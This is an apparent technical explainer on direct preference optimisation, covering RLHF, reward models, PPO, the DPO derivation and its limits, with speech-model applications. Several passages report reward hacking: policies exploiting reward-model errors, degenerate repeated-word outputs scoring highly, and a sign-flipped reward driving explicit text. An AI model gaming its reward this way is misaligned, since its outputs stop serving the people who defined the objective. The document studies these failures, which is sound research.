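# Direct preference optimisation: training without a reward model, from text to speech and other generative models

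## Training on human preferences before 2023

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generative model on pairs of outputs in which one output is better than the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*, as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate network to score outputs as people would, and then train the generative model by trial and error to get high scores. DPO has the same aim but needs only one classification loss, computed on the pairs. Researchers have since applied it to models that generate images, sound and speech.

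The DPO loss is derived directly from the mathematics of RLHF and shares most of its assumptions, so an explanation of DPO has to start with RLHF, the older method.

### Generative models as policies

A generative model takes an input x, such as a question, and produces an output y. It assigns a probability, π(y | x), to each possible output and generates one by drawing at random from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a *policy*. The literature on preference training uses the same word for the generative model. Training a policy on preferences means shifting probability towards the outputs that people like, and it matters a good deal whether the probability of a given output can be calculated.

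For a language model the calculation is easy. The model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the steps, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

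Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 form a sequence with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying, and a single pass of the network over a finished text computes every term. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each have a combined probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Because these values are so small, preference methods rarely use them on their own and instead compare the probabilities that two models give to the same text.

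The probability of an output cannot be computed as such a product in diffusion models, which generate most synthetic images and some synthetic audio. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a fixed process that gradually turns data into noise and a network that learns to reverse it. Countless paths lead from noise to the same image, and the image's probability is an integral over all of them. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, calls these integrals intractable and describes the usual workaround, which is to train on a lower bound of the log-likelihood. The likelihood of a single image can be estimated by solving a differential equation, but this is too slow to repeat at every training step. A preference loss that contains π(y | x) therefore needs a substitute for that term to work on a diffusion model.

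### Speech tokens and measures of speech

Speech is a continuous waveform, but a language model can generate it using a neural codec, a compression network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts each short slice of audio into one or more speech tokens, which are entries in a learned codebook. The decoder turns these tokens back into sound.

The system in *SpeechAlign* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a codec that represents each slice of audio as eight layers of tokens. A language model reads the text and generates the first layer one token at a time. A second model fills in the other seven, using the first layer and a three-second clip of the voice to be copied, and the decoder converts all eight into a waveform. The product formula holds for the first layer exactly as it does for text, so a preference method designed for language models can train that part of the system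 with little change.

Work on generated speech often uses automatic measures, including word error rate (WER) and speaker similarity. To calculate WER, a speech recogniser transcribes the clip, and the number of wrong, missing and added words is divided by the number of words in the intended text. Two errors in a twenty-word sentence give a WER of 10%. Speaker similarity measures how closely the generated voice matches the voice in a reference clip. A network converts both clips into vectors, called speaker embeddings, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

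Zhang and colleagues used both measures to find out how much their system lost at each stage. On read audiobook sentences, the recogniser's error rate was 3.4% for the original recordings. It rose to 5.9% when the second model rebuilt the speech from the recordings' own first-layer tokens, and to 7.2% when the language model had generated those tokens. Speaker similarity was 0.93 with the recordings' tokens and 0.87 with generated ones. The recogniser and the rebuilding step therefore introduce some of the error even when the language model is not involved.

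The remaining measure is a predicted quality score. Listening tests, in which people rate clips from 1 to 5, are slow and expensive, so researchers train neural networks to estimate the average rating. Common ones are UTMOS, which came from work on synthetic speech, and NISQA and DNSMOS, which came from work on telephone-style transmission and noise removal. A high score from one does not guarantee a high score from another. None of the three kinds of measure covers everything a listener notices; for example, a flat, mechanical reading can have a word error rate of zero.

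### Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) later established the order of the training stages on a summarisation task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions and introduced the resulting InstructGPT models.

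The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and training raises the probability of those answers. This gives the model the right format and manner, but Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that the loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. Training also raises the probability of every human-written answer, including the poor ones.

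Next comes the reward model, a network that gives any output a numerical score r(x, y). People find it hard to give consistent absolute marks, so developers ask for comparisons. Contractors for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which produced between 6 and 36 pairs at a time. To turn comparisons into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices, and the standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

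P(y₁ is preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring output is preferred with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every output for a prompt doesn't change them.

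The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model in which a layer with a single number as its output replaces the layer that predicts tokens. If y_w is the preferred output in a pair and y_l the dispreferred one, the training loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over all pairs. This is ordinary binary classification. When the reward model scores the preferred output 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. When it scores the dispreferred output 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

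Reward models predict human preferences imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs predicted which response a labeller preferred 72% of the time for labellers whose comparisons it was trained on, and 70% of the time for other labellers. The labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the model's errors partly reflect real disagreement between people.

### The KL-constrained objective and PPO

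In the last stage, the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Maximising the score alone goes badly. When Ziegler and colleagues removed all restraint from a model they were training to write cheerful fiction, it produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", which their scorer rated highly. The objective therefore has a second term:

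maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E is an average over prompts and over outputs that the policy π generates. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as π concentrates on outputs that π_ref would rarely produce.

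The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. In practice the penalty is subtracted from the score of each output, which becomes r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. If an answer is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy, the log ratio is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points of reward. The change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the answer at least that much higher than the alternatives. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase the reward. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 for two summarisation tasks, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports 0.05 as its usual setting, with a lower value for 70-billion-parameter reward models.

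Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are somewhat reliable. The penalty also preserves qualities of the reference policy that the reward doesn't measure. In the cheerful-fiction task, people judged only the mood of the text, and the penalty alone kept it grammatical and on topic. In theory, the objective has an exact solution, which became the starting point for DPO.

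Finding that optimum with a real network is harder, because generation involves choosing discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass through those choices. All three OpenAI teams used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had developed for simulated robots and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In each cycle of PPO, the current policy generates a batch of outputs. The reward model scores them, and another network, the value function, predicts the reward expected at each point in the sequence. The advantage is the difference between the actual and predicted reward, and it indicates whether a token did better or worse than expected. Several rounds of updates then raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the rest.

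PPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, to prevent one batch from changing the policy too much. If a token has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't improve the objective any further. On seven robot-control tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no restraint on the updates. Language-model training used both clipping, which limits the size of each step, and the penalty with β, which limits the total distance from the reference policy.

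In human evaluations, models trained on human preferences outperformed much larger models trained without them. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, while they preferred summaries from a supervised model ten times its size to the references 43% of the time. Labellers also preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

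### What the pipeline costs

PPO training involves four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. In the summarisation project, each had as many as 6.7 billion parameters, for a total of about 27 billion, and two of the four were trained at the same time. Generating text during training adds computation, since the policy has to produce each output token by token before an update can use it. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million episodes per model, each requiring a newly generated output. The reinforcement learning stage of the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days.

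The procedure was also delicate. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, so they used one with 6 billion parameters. Ziegler and colleagues saw runs with the same β but different random seeds end at quite different distances from the reference policy, so they wrote a controller that adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance. In another of their runs, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but training still kept the model's output close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned overnight to write only that kind of text.

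The last difficulty is that the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model, which more computing power does not fix. When Stiennon and colleagues lowered the penalty step by step, human ratings of the summaries first rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effect without the expense of human labels. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The large model's score again rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, it followed the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the smaller reward model.

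Their experiments also cast doubt on how much protection β gives. A higher penalty made training settle earlier on the curve but did not change the true score at any given distance, so it did no more than stopping early would have. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much human preference data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this law closely. Under this law, ten times as many comparisons support an increase of only about 2.3 in the KL divergence.

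Even a perfect reward model reproduces flaws in the human judgements it learns from. In the 2019 summarisation work, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the posts. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers in a hurry were checking for little besides accuracy.

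## The 2023 derivation that removes the reward model

In RLHF, human comparisons train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well on it. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the search. For any reward, a formula gives the policy that maximises the KL-constrained objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives the reward for which a given policy is optimal. They substituted this expression into the reward model's loss and obtained a loss on the policy itself.

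### The optimal policy for a known reward

Suppose that the reward r(x, y) is already known. Both terms of the objective, the reward and the KL penalty, are averages over outputs drawn from the policy, so they fit into a single average:

maximise E[r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation. Writing r/β as log exp(r/β) then merges the two terms into the logarithm of one fraction:

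minimise E[log (π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

The denominator multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. These products don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities, but dividing each of them by their total makes them so. The total is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

and the resulting distribution is

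π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise can be written as KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference policy, but not on π, so training cannot change it. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is π*. Rafailov and colleagues took this solution from earlier work on reinforcement learning and added a way to use it.

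A prompt with only three possible responses shows the formula at work. Let β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log of optimal / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to Z, about 2.79, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. C, the best response, goes from least to most probable, but A keeps a probability of 0.18. A policy that always produced C would have a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 1.61, leaving 0.39. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, leaving 1.03, which is higher than for either of the other two policies.

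A smaller β moves the optimum further from the reference policy. With β = 10, the optimal probabilities are 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, close to those of the reference policy. With β = 0.1, C has more than 99.9% of the probability.

### How the partition function cancels

Z is easy to compute for three responses, but for a language model the sum runs over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and each would need its own probability and reward.

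Sampling doesn't help much either. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over outputs from the reference policy, so one could in principle estimate it from a sample. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated that this would take about 10⁴⁰ outputs per prompt when β = 0.1 and the rewards follow a standard normal distribution. At that β, an output that scores one point higher counts about 22,000 times as much in the average, so nearly all of Z comes from outputs with rewards so high that the reference policy practically never produces them.

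Without Z, nobody can calculate π* from a reward. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by working in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

In the example, log Z is 1.03. Adding it to the log ratios in the last column of the table gives the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Without log Z, all three rewards are too low by the same amount, so the differences between them are still correct. For example, C exceeds A by 0.97 − (−1.03) = 2.

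The Bradley-Terry model needs only these differences. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

P(y₁ is preferred to y₂) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

A language model can compute every probability on the right. Rafailov and colleagues derived a similar expression for rankings of more than two outputs, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists.

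The cancellation depends on having two outputs for one prompt. When people instead rate single outputs, for example with a thumbs-up, there is no second reward to subtract, and training has to learn Z for each prompt, as *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) explains. Matrenok and colleagues handled single outputs without learning Z by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher. The quantiles of the reference policy's own outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards were, so Z has an exact value, β(exp(1/β) − 1), or about 2,200 at β = 0.1.

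### The loss and the implicit reward

The last step replaces the unknown π* with π, the network in training. Rafailov and colleagues chose its parameters by maximum likelihood, which means making the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred output y_w and a dispreferred output y_l, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]),

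averaged over all pairs. This is the reward model's loss from RLHF with one substitution. In place of a score from a separate network, it has the *implicit reward*,

r̂(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

which is positive for outputs that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. The implicit reward of the preferred sample minus that of the dispreferred sample is the *margin*, and the loss is −log σ(margin). A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes a common misunderstanding here: DPO has no separate reward model, but it still learns one, in the form of the policy.

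Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2, or 0.693. If a labeller preferred C to A in the example, the loss for that pair is 0.313 at a margin of 1. If the policy reaches the optimal probabilities of 0.18 for A and 0.53 for C, the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.127.

A larger margin would lower the loss on this pair further, but training should stop at 2 because labellers don't always agree. With a reward difference of 2, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 88% of them choose C and 12% choose A. Averaged over both kinds of label, the loss is 0.693 at a margin of 0, falls to 0.365 at a margin of 2 and rises again to 0.495 at a margin of 4. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the expected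 loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the preference, log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the share of people who prefer the first output. The loss has this minimum only if the dataset includes labels favouring each output. If a pair has a single label, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

For real text, the log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the preferred answer has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference policy, and the dispreferred answer has −45 and −41. The log ratios are 2 and −4, and their difference is 6. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. The preferred answer is about 7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy, and the dispreferred answer is about a fiftieth as probable.

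The loss requires only these four numbers for each pair. Training uses two networks, one of them frozen, where PPO uses four. Because the pairs are fixed, developers can compute the reference policy's log-probabilities once, store them and remove that network from memory. The policy does not need to generate text during training.

### A positive margin and the more probable output

A positive margin means that training has shifted probability towards the preferred output relative to the dispreferred one, but the preferred output may still be the less probable of the two. In the example, the reference policy gives A 2.5 times the probability of C. At a margin of 0.5, A is still about 1.5 times as probable, and C becomes the more probable only above a margin of 0.92. Wills and colleagues add that both outputs can lose probability while the margin grows, as long as the dispreferred one loses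 more.

Even the optimal policy, π*, may favour the worse of two outputs. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out when this happens. The log-odds of the two outputs under π* are their log-odds under the reference policy plus the reward difference divided by β. If the reference policy favours the worse output, π* does too when that preference is strong enough or β is large enough. With β = 3, the optimal probabilities in the example are 0.38 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.30 for C, so A, the worst response, remains the most probable.

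Yang and colleagues concluded that the derivation of DPO tacitly assumes that the optimal policy always favours the output people prefer, and that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when this holds. The claim about equivalence seems too strong. The algebra above never uses the assumption, and by their own account the optimum of RLHF also favours the worse output in their examples. The examples show a weakness of the KL-constrained objective, which DPO and RLHF share. They are still a good reason not to treat a low DPO loss as proof that a model now prefers the right answers.

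### What the gradient does to a pair

The gradient of the loss shows what each training step does:

gradient = −β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the part in square brackets pushes the log-probability of the preferred sample up and that of the dispreferred sample down. The two pushes act on the same parameters and can interfere, so the preferred sample's probability does not always rise in practice.

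The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong ranking. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2, and rises to 0.88 at a margin of −2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and gives little weight to those it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

This weight is also the only place where the reference policy affects the gradient. The reference policy is frozen, so its log-probabilities contribute nothing to the square brackets. Without the weight, each step would push the two probabilities apart just as hard, however far the policy had already moved.

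Rafailov and colleagues reported that an unweighted version can make a language model degenerate. Their evidence came from unlikelihood training, an older method that raises the log-probability of preferred outputs and lowers that of dispreferred ones without a weight. When they applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, the model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the training can keep improving its objective indefinitely by making the dispreferred text less likely. They kept this method as a baseline for a film-review task but left it out of the summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its outputs there were mostly meaningless.

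The failure shows that training needs something to slow it down, but it does not single out DPO's particular weight. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC-HF), which appeared shortly before DPO, uses a simpler brake. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the loss for a pair is

max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)),

plus a term that keeps raising the probability of a good example answer. The push on a pair has constant strength until the preferred output's log-probability exceeds the other's by δ, and then it stops. The ranking term has no reference policy, and developers choose δ by hand. In DPO, the push fades gradually, and the derivation from the RLHF objective determines how quickly. Two other methods from the same period, RRHF and PRO, also train on rankings without reinforcement learning, but both still use scores from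 a reward model.

*SP^2DPO* (2026) points out that the constant β multiplies the whole gradient step and also sits inside the weight, where it determines how quickly the weight shrinks as the difference between the two log ratios grows. At the start, the product of β and the weight is 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.25 for β = 0.5. When this difference reaches 10, the margins are 1 and 5, and the products are 0.027 and 0.003. A larger β therefore gives stronger steps at first and much weaker ones later, so using a different β for each pair is not the same as multiplying each pair's loss by a constant.

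Because the weight depends on the change since the start, it can also shrink too early. Yang and colleagues described pairs for which the reference policy gives the preferred output a much lower probability than the other, so that the weight falls while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. The effect is larger when β is larger. Suppose the preferred output starts out a thousand times less probable than the other. By the time the two are equally probable, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.33 if β = 0.1, but to 0.001 if β = 1.

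### Theorem 1 and the rewards that DPO can represent

Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO can express the same preferences as a reward network, provided that the policy can be any probability distribution. This holds even though a reward network can output any number, while the probabilities behind DPO's implicit reward must add up to 1.

They began by sorting rewards into equivalence classes. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

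r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) to every reward multiplies both the numerator of π* and the partition function by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels. Comparisons therefore can't be used to identify which member of a class is the true reward, but the choice doesn't affect the optimal policy.

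By Theorem 1, if β is positive and the reference policy gives every output a probability above zero, each of these classes contains a reward of the form β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] for some policy π. The proof takes any reward in the class, with optimal policy π*, and subtracts β log Z(x) from it. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward belongs to the same class. By the inversion formula, the new reward equals β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. For the three responses, the subtraction turns the rewards 0, 1 and 2 into −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97.

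Each class of equivalent rewards has exactly one member for which the partition function equals 1. Adding a constant to that reward would multiply all the policy's probabilities by the same factor, and they would no longer add up to 1. DPO removes the arbitrary constant in the reward by choosing this member.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain some of PPO's instability. The constant does not affect the best policy, but leaving it in the reward can make PPO's gradient estimates very noisy. Developers therefore train a value function to estimate it, or subtract the score of a human-written answer. The implicit reward needs no such correction because the constant has already been removed.

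### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that training a particular network on a particular dataset will find it.

The proof assumes that π can assign any probabilities to texts. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, and changing the probability of one text changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, showed that when the network cannot express the true reward, DPO finds the closest reward the network can express. Which reward counts as closest depends on how often each kind of pair appears in the data.

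They constructed a small case in which this goes wrong. Three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has only one adjustable parameter, θ, and the probabilities of the best, middle and worst responses are proportional to exp(−θ), exp(θ) and 1. Raising θ therefore makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely. Nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between the middle and worst responses, and DPO raises θ to fit them. With β = 10, θ becomes about 0.1, and the probabilities of the best, middle and worst responses become 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.97, even though the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and are unlimited in number. The drop is small because the analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the policy near its starting point. Reinforcement learning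 with the true reward would lower θ instead.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) showed that, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, DPO and RLHF reach the same result if the policy network can express the optimal policy and the reward network can express the true reward. If only the policy network falls short, RLHF still finds the best policy that network can express, while DPO may not. If only the reward network falls short, DPO has the advantage because it doesn't rely on a faulty reward model. Neither method is consistently better when both networks fall short.

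With limited data, the two methods can differ even when both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues considered a reward that depends on only k of d possible features. After n comparisons, a reward model trained to look for a few relevant features can reach an error of roughly k log d / n, while DPO's error is at least on the order of d / n. With 5 relevant features out of 1,000, these bounds are about 35 / n and 1,000 / n, ignoring constants. Their example shows that such a gap is possible, but does not show that it is typical of language models.

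The theorem is also limited to preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model, and human preferences may not. Suppose 88% of people prefer summary P to summary Q, and 88% prefer Q to R. Each preference has log-odds of 2, so under Bradley-Terry the log-odds of P over R must be 4, and 98% of people should prefer P to R. If only 88% do, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the majority preferences consistently rank P first, Q second and R third. Wills and colleagues proved that a larger network cannot remove this error. A separate reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss has the same limitation, so this is no reason to prefer RLHF to DPO.

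The form of the reward also affects what a network learns from the same examples. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit rewards and ordinary reward models with the same comparisons, loss and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then tested how well each ranked new pairs of answers. The implicit rewards were usually less accurate than the ordinary reward models when the researchers paraphrased the answers or translated them into another language. On mathematics and code, which were new to both, the implicit rewards did about as well or better.

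Razin and colleagues traced the difference to how each reward is computed. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and two answers with the same meaning tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward is a sum over specific tokens, so raising the reward of one answer may leave that of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.

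They also showed that a model can have an accurate implicit reward and still fail to produce correct outputs. In one experiment, a model with a billion parameters learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but none of the routes it generated were correct. The ranking depends on how much each output's probability has changed relative to the reference policy. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 can come from raising an output's probability by a factor of 22,000. If that probability started at 10⁻²⁰, it would still be only 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so in practice the model would never generate that output.

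Nor does the theorem say how probability should move among outputs that appear in no training pair, which the loss constrains only indirectly.

### The original recipe for pairs and the reference policy

Rafailov and colleagues proposed that developers sample two outputs from the reference policy for each prompt and have people mark which one they prefer. The policy being trained starts as a copy of the reference policy and learns from these pairs, so the comparisons cover outputs that it already tends to produce when training begins.

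New comparisons are expensive, so most developers would rather reuse a public dataset. Its outputs usually came from an SFT model, and Rafailov and colleagues recommended using that model as the reference policy. When it wasn't available, they fine-tuned another model on the dataset's preferred outputs and used that instead. This makes the dataset's outputs more probable under the reference policy and reduces the mismatch with the unknown model that produced them. But because the substitute learns only from the preferred output in each pair, it is a biased copy of the missing model.

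Their own three tasks followed the recipe to different degrees:

- For film reviews, they fine-tuned a GPT-2 model and sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. This gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all. A sentiment classifier took the place of human labellers.
- For Reddit summaries, they reused the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The summaries came from a different SFT model that had received similar training.
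- For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations published by the AI company Anthropic. The model that wrote the answers was unknown, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a publicly available language model, on the preferred answers and used the result as the reference policy.

The default settings were β = 0.1, 64 pairs per batch and a learning rate of 0.000001, with β = 0.5 for summarisation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, several months passed before other developers found suitable data and realised how small the learning rate had to be. The method's wide adoption then began with the chat model Zephyr-β in October 2023.

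The algebra does not depend on following the recommended recipe. The expression for the reward in terms of the policy holds for any output with a positive reference probability, so a pair can contain text from a stronger model or a human writer, or, in speech, a recording of a real person. The loss is computed the same way for these outputs, even if the reference policy would almost never have generated them.

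## Whether DPO matches reinforcement learning on text, 2023 to 2026

In theory, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy when the data are unlimited and both networks can represent the correct solution. Real training meets neither condition, so the two methods have to be compared by experiment. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO ahead of PPO in 2023. In 2024, studies with larger models and better-tuned PPO found PPO ahead, by a small margin on general benchmarks and a large one on programming.

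### The experiments of the 2023 paper

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task for which they knew the true reward. The policy continued the opening of a film review, and the sentiment classifier that had labelled the training pairs also scored the results. This let them plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference policy. They did 22 training runs with several methods, including DPO with β from 0.05 to 5 and PPO with target KL divergences from 3 to 12, and tested each policy every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence.

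DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the difference. Both methods optimise the same objective, but PPO fell further short of the maximum, even though Rafailov and colleagues had tuned its settings.

The Reddit task used real human preferences. DPO and PPO started from the same supervised version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO's about 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less.

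A lead of four points is smaller than the effect of changing the judge's prompt. In a direct comparison of the two methods, people preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its prompt asked for a concise summary, but 47% when the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because it came closer to human judgement. The human figure comes from 272 responses, so its margin of error is about 6 points even if every response was independent.

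DPO's lead was larger on news articles, which were not used in the preference training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts, but this evidently gave it no advantage on news.

The dialogue task had no adequate PPO baseline. The only PPO model available was a public one, and Rafailov and colleagues found no prompt or temperature that made it better than Pythia-2.8B without preference training. As a substitute, they generated 128 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this compute-intensive procedure or better. The 2023 evidence in favour of DPO came from models with at most 6 billion parameters, relied heavily on GPT-4 as a judge, and included an adequate PPO baseline on only two of the three tasks.

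### Better-tuned PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found three ways to improve PPO: normalising the advantages, using much larger batches, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the policy being trained. They tested these on APPS, a collection of programming problems, with a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model that had five attempts at each problem. After SFT, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems. Basic PPO with batches of 64 lowered this to 18.0%, which on its own would suggest that PPO harms the model. Normalisation brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and the moving reference policy raised it to 44.4%.

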